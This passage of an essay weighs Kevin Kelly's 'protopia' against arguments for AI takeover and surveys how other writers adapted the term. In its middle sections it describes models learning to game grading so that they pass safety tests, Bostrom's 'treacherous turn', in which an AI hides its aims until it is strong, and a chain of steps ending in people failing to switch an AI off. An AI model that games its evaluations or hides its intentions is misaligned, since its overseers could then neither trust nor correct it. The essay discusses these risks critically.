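where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the AI's "50% time horizon". Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put it at around 110 minutes for the best models of the time.

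Progress then sped up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that it had already reached about 12 hours by early March, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out on November 20. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

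This refutes Kelly's statement that no such measure exists, but doing longer tasks is not the same as being more intelligent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons could be off by a factor of more than two.

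The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are mainly software tasks that a computer can score against clear criteria. The November update added tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Even there, the best models improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

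Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and compares METR's trend with data on the work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of task that AI can handle by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, and that the gap is widening. Faisal puts the real-world task lengths at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

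Kelly could still argue that AI is improving much more slowly at ordinary work than at tests. But that is little reassurance about a takeover, which doesn't require exponential growth. Steady or irregular improvement would be enough if it was too fast for people to keep track of.

### Thinkism

Kelly's last claim is that thinking alone does not produce progress. He calls it "thinkism" to believe that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no AI could work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and cells grow at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and people still have to check them against reality.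 Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science significantly, but he doesn't think it will produce instant discoveries.

Mathematics doesn't require physical experiments, and AI has transformed it within months. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

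In this field, then, a shortage of intelligence did hold back progress. But Kelly's examples came from biology and physics, and a proof about prime numbers isn't evidence of whether an AI could cure cancer without years of experiments. His claim about biology remains plausible and untested.

For a takeover, the more important question is whether AI research resembles mathematics or biology. Kelly is right that inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error, but these experiments run on computers, and AI can write and run them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study inside Anthropic. The study estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the speedup.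 METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of speed is also far from a jump to superhuman AI within months. But it means that Good's loop has begun while AI still can't design an evaluation that METR would use.

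### Asteroids

Kelly admits at the end of the 2017 essay that he could be wrong. He puts the chance of "some kind of AI singularity" at "greater than zero", though he considers it highly unlikely, and he agrees that engineers should try to give AI values that match human ones. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike. He thinks people should support the B612 Foundation, which works to protect the earth from asteroids, but shouldn't let the threat govern their decisions about climate change or city planning.

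The asteroid comparison depends on the two risks being about equally small. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the earth, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Companies are also spending heavily to make AI more capable, while nothing people do makes the next asteroid come sooner. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction from AI this decade above 10%. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) endorses the criticism that Hubinger made the number up.

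That criticism is fair, but it also applies to Kelly's "highly unlikely". A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, the rate of ruin that would cancel the expected gain from a century of protopian progress. City planners could reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk but not a 1% annual risk, so Kelly needs some way of telling which is closer to the truth.

### What Kelly says in 2026

In his July essay, Kelly calls AI the most powerful technology people have invented and says it will bring "the greatest problems we have ever had". He still thinks a better world can come about without a singularity.

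In September he told Gilman that people can recognize a singularity only in retrospect. He gave the example of language, which reorganized human society without early humans recognizing the change as it began. Every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before liftoff, so Kelly expects the AI singularity to always seem imminent. He also finds it silly that people expect AI either to create heaven on earth or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between". Gilman agrees, and compares the talk in Silicon Valley to earlier political movements that promised a final judgment in this world.

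People can sound religious about AI, and they do neglect the many outcomes between paradise and extinction, but this is weak evidence about how likely extinction is. If people can recognize a singularity only afterwards, protopia has a serious problem, because it may then be too late to correct the change. Language developed slowly, and its speakers survived to deal with the consequences. Kelly says in the July essay that people will need decades to understand the real drawbacks of language models, but by METR's measure the models change enormously in a single year.

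In his essay *New Units of Knowledge* (November 2026), Kelly concedes that AI may not be a "normal technology" but offers another reason for calm. He expects many AIs with different strengths and costs, and says no single AI will ever be as smart as all of them together. This argument is more promising than his claims about intelligence, since AIs with different goals might keep one another in check. However, he also expects hundreds or even millions of them to work together on large projects, and people could lose control to a group of AIs as easily as to one.

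### Slow institutions and a three-year warning

Kelly's conclusion could hold even if his theory of intelligence is wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They argue that people and organizations change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. If so, people would have time to notice harms and respond, however capable the models became. They don't rely on that alone, and also call for reforming institutions and making society more resilient before the harms arrive.

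At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. A model that does this well would pass the tests people rely on to detect problems.

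Slow institutions protect well against harms that spread as people adopt a technology, such as those from cars and pesticides. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI has ten years to learn from other hospitals' mistakes. But the hospital's caution would not help with the danger Christiano describes, which could begin inside the company that trains the model, where the model is already in use and has computers to work on.

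## Who took up protopia and how they changed it

Within months of Kelly's post, other people wanted to make protopia more ambitious. One was Heather Schlegel, a technology futurist, according to a short notice in the September/October 2011 issue of *The Futurist*, the magazine of the World Future Society (2011). She thought protopia should be a positive portrayal of the future, and that protopians should actively tackle big problems and develop new tools and ways of thinking. Several people who adopted the word after her were also unsatisfied with an improvement of 1% a year.

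### Jason Crawford's faster version

Progress studies is a movement of writers and researchers who study what causes technological and social progress and how to get more of it. One of them, Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, discussed protopia on Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*. According to the hosts' summary, he expects constant small improvements to add up to profound change, with each innovation speeding up the next. This differs from Kelly, who describes steady progress of 1 or 2%.

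Crawford also uses the word in his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. In the chapter *The Unlimited Horizon, part 2*, published by The Roots of Progress in August 2025, he quotes Kelly's 2011 post and proposes a "dynamic protopia" in place of a static utopia. He agrees with Kelly that a final state is neither possible nor desirable, and thinks people should judge a society by its rate of improvement. To show how small improvements compound, he gives the example of refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners, which each looked like a mere convenience but together transformed housework and helped to change the role of women.

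Crawford wants much more than Kelly does. He thinks life could become ten times better. At Kelly's 1% a year, that would take about 230 years, and at 2% about 116. Crawford gives no date, but he expects life to be far more fast-paced than anything people have known. He imagines cures for all disease and for aging, flying cars, and control of the weather, though he calls all this speculative. He also thought AI might soon answer every open question in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude fifteen months later, in November 2026.

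Crawford describes the result as a life without "pain, suffering, or death", which sounds a lot like utopia, but he says people would still have goals and problems, even if these would look like luxuries to us. Kelly expects more powerful technology to bring bigger problems, and Crawford's version leaves out much of that trouble. One reader objected that people don't understand natural systems well enough to master them, and would replace them with something less resilient. The reader offered no evidence, but Kelly would expect this kind of side effect from Crawford's suggestion to eliminate mosquito species with gene editing.

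*Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*, an earlier chapter by Crawford, takes problems more seriously. It calls its approach "solutionism" and mentions neither Kelly nor protopia. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that population growth would outrun the wheat supply after 1931, and called on chemists to make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process for this by 1913. Crookes expected later generations to face the food problem again, which they did in the 1960s. By then the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed new wheat varieties, and Mexican yields more than tripled.

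Crawford's view that all solutions are temporary resembles Kelly's, but that doesn't show he took it from Kelly. The wheat story also differs from Kelly's method of watching a technology in use and then correcting it. Crookes predicted the shortage 33 years ahead, and chemists had a remedy 18 years before the date he gave.

Kelly and Crawford have also shared a publisher, Freethink. It serialized Crawford's manifesto, and Kelly's video *How we build the future* appeared in The Progress Issue, its joint project with Big Think. The only clear evidence that Kelly influenced Crawford is the quotation in the 2025 chapter.

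### Michael Shermer's argument from cars to AI

Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, first used protopia to describe moral progress. In *The Moral Arc* (2015) he argues that science and reason have gradually led people to treat one another better, and he hopes for more small steps of this kind instead of a revolution in pursuit of a perfect society. He keeps Kelly's slow pace but looks for improvement in how people treat one another instead of in how many choices they have. This avoids a difficulty with counting choices, because ending slavery was an improvement even though it took options away from slave owners.

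Shermer soon applied the idea to AI. In 2015 the online magazine Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. According to Unearned Wisdom's *Book Summaries*, Shermer answered with a comparison to cars, which never learned to fly as people in the 1950s had imagined, but slowly became safer and smarter. He used the comparison again in *Why artificial intelligence is not an existential threat*, and in July 2024 in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. The 2024 article lists more than twenty improvements to cars since the 1950s, from seat belts to automatic emergency braking. His argument runs roughly as follows:

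1. Most technologies improve in small steps, and none has ever led to a utopia or a dystopia.
2. AI is also improving in small steps.
3. People will therefore see any danger from AI in time to correct it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Kelly's claim is about all technologies taken together, and one invention can be far worse than the average. Small steps can also be hard to foresee. The Web developed in public over several years, and it still surprised the people who followed it most closely. Shermer himself quotes Kelly's account of how people in the 1990s, including Kelly, expected the Web to be a better kind of television and missed that its users would make most of the content.

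Shermer says the "treacherous turn" will come with road signs. Nick Bostrom uses the term for the moment when an AI that has behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop behaving well. An AI planning such a turn would have good reason to hide the signs, so Shermer needs an argument that it would fail. His claim also assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for people to react, which believers in a fast takeoff dispute.

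Shermer has other reasons for calm, including his view that an AI without feelings can't want anything. A critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objects that Shermer seems to think a superintelligence would need emotions or consciousness to be a threat. Shermer's own article contains evidence that a machine can pursue a goal well enough to defeat people without feeling anything. IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and, as he points out, didn't even know it was playing a game.

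Shermer also borrows an argument from the engineer Alan Winfield, who thinks disaster is improbable because it depends on a long series of conditions. People would have to build a human-level AI, which would have to understand how it works, improve itself to superintelligence and start consuming resources, and people would then have to fail to switch it off. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is about 3%. At 80% each, it is 33%. Counting the steps is therefore of very little use without estimating how likely each one is. Some steps are also likely to occur together. An AI that can redesign itself, for example, probably understands how it works.

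Shermer's history of the car gives some reason to expect that AI products will keep getting better and that their makers will fix many everyday faults. He doesn't entirely dismiss the larger risks, and he recommends a paper from the Center for AI Safety that lists four main concerns: malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organizations and rogue AIs.

### Monika Bielskyte's objection

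Monika Bielskyte, a futures researcher, thinks Kelly gives technology the role that belongs to people. She published her *Protopia Futures* framework in May 2021 with more than thirty collaborators. In a passage quoted in *Monika Bielskyte wants futures-thinking and SF to push towards "Protopia"*, she calls Kelly's idea an extension of his "techno-utopian thought". She argues that innovation without "humanitarian evolution" always leads to dystopia, and that people must address past and present injustice instead of relying on temporary technical fixes. She wants to put previously marginalized people at the center, especially Indigenous, queer and disabled people.

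She keeps Kelly's view that protopia is a process without an end point, but her stories of the future are set no more than thirty years ahead and mostly on Earth. In *Unpacking Protopia Futures Framework*, a November 2021 interview on Voices of VR, she says that the future is first of all about politics, culture and social change, and that science and technology come from these.

Her own life supports her argument. In an interview with Flux, she says that as a child she took part in the Baltic Way, a human chain across Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and that about 30% of their population joined it. The Soviet Union had seemed permanent, but it collapsed. Lithuania became free, while Belarus, half an hour from Lithuania's capital, has what she calls Europe's longest-lasting dictatorship. Both countries could use much the same technology, so technology doesn't explain the difference.

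Kelly has a partial reply. He admires the Amish for deciding together which technologies to accept, and complains in the Progress Issue video that he and his friends are "certainly not doing it collectively". He also credits laws and libraries for progress, not just gadgets. But he believes the technium has some autonomy and that new technologies will inevitably arrive, so Bielskyte isn't misreading him. In the New York Times article that Leonhard quotes, the gains likewise come from technology "enhancing the natural evolutionary process". González Pascual, a Spanish academic, had already criticized protopia and the technium in 2016 for idealizing what a technological revolution can do for society.

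Kelly has less to say about past injustice, and compounding makes the problem worse. If average income in one country is fifty times that in another and both grow by 1% a year, the ratio never changes and the gap in dollars keeps widening. If the poorer country grows by 2% instead, it needs about 400 years to catch up. East Asia caught up much faster, and Kelly could point to the Asian cities where he saw factories replace rice paddies within a couple of years. This is good evidence that growth can reduce inequality between countries, but growth does nothing for people whose land or labor was taken unless they share in it.

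Bielskyte goes too far in saying innovation without moral progress "always" ends in dystopia. Life expectancy has more than doubled in every region of the world, including under some brutal governments. She is less gloomy in the Flux interview, where she says the present is far from the worst moment in history and describes protopian thinking as "trying and learning". Kelly could accept that, but probably not the subtitle of her article in Resilience's *Protopia Futures* (2022), which offers visions for a "post-growth world".

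### Hanzi Freinacht and the capacity to improve

Hanzi Freinacht, the pen name of a philosophical writer, drops the steady yearly gain from Kelly's definition of protopia. Solarpunk Stories' *Protopia or Utopia?*, a newsletter article about fiction and design that imagine a greener future, summarizes the argument. Freinacht agrees with Kelly that utopia is a bad goal, because attempts to remake society to fit a few visionaries' plans end in disaster. But Freinacht finds Kelly's protopia too incremental to inspire anyone, and defines it instead by people's shared capacity to move in directions they all want. Freinacht still wants a broad vision of how a radically better society might work, as long as nobody treats it as a fixed blueprint.

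This definition works better when there are bad years. A society that improves by 1% in each of nine years and loses 5% in the tenth is still almost 4% better off after the decade. It stopped being a protopia in the tenth year by Kelly's wording, but it is still one by Freinacht's if people can recover and learn from what happened.

It also reveals a danger that a yearly gain can hide. A government could close the courts and newspapers that expose harmful products while incomes kept rising by 1% a year. Kelly's measure would show progress until something went badly wrong, even though the society had already lost much of its ability to correct mistakes. Because extinction would end that ability for good, preventing extinction becomes part of the goal, whereas Kelly has to add it as an exception to his usual method.

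A capacity is hard to measure, however. One could time how long people take to fix a harm after they discover it. Industrial farming would do badly on this test, since Kelly expected its known harms to last for decades. There may also be few "directions they all want." The Amish and their neighbors disagree about cars, for example, and Freinacht's definition doesn't settle what to do when a change helps one group and hurts another.

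### The Protopian Prize

In 2011 Kelly challenged his readers to name a single science-fiction future that was both plausible and desirable. In 2026 Metagov, an organization that works on self-government online, launched the Protopian Prize, a contest that pays people to write one. Kelly is a judge. The call for entries, *Write the story of humanity's future*, starts from his premise that people must imagine a better world before they can create it. The contest is for stories of continuous, incremental progress toward a future "workably better than today".

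The judges include several science-fiction writers, among them Karl Schroeder, who gives the terms in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*. Writers could submit unpublished stories of 500 to 6,000 words between May 1 and July 31, 2026, in two categories with a $5,000 prize each. One category is about "public AI", which is AI built for public benefit, perhaps under collective instead of corporate ownership. The other is about democratic institutions. By late September, Metagov had named no winners on the Protopian Prize's web page, *The Fiction Contest*.

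The prize keeps Kelly's slow pace but adds a political program that was never part of his protopia. Metagov's *Seminar*, the launch event announcement, suggests that writers in the AI category ask how AI could serve human creativity instead of exploiting it, and which laws would make AI help workers instead of replacing them. Writers in the democracy category might ask how society as a whole could decide "what kinds of new technologies get developed". That is closer to Bielskyte's view than to Kelly's, since he thinks people can shape a technology but can't decide whether it arrives.

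None of the sample questions about AI concerns losing control of it. A writer could still choose that subject, and it would be a hard test of protopian fiction, because the writer would have to explain how people noticed the danger in time. A convincing winning story would answer Kelly's 2011 challenge, but it could make the future it describes more likely only by giving someone the idea of building it.

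### How the versions compare

Of these writers, only Shermer depends on protopia as a forecast. If AI doesn't develop as gradually as cars did, he loses his main reason for expecting enough time to react. Crawford does expect progress to accelerate, but he fills his chapter with things that "might" happen and offers them as a future worth building, so he mainly treats protopia as an aim. Schlegel and the organizers of the prize do the same, though the organizers also ask writers for practical steps. Bielskyte combines an aim, justice for people whom earlier visions of the future left out, with a method, imagining futures together with them. Freinacht's version comes closest to a method of steering, since it is about whether a society can change course at all.

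These aims can conflict. Crawford and Bielskyte both quote or discuss Kelly, and both describe protopia as a process with no final state. But Crawford wants enormous growth in energy use and the settlement of other planets, while Bielskyte hopes for a world after growth and criticizes plans for expansion into space as neocolonial. They disagree about what would be better, but both can call their futures protopian because Kelly's definition requires only that things get better.
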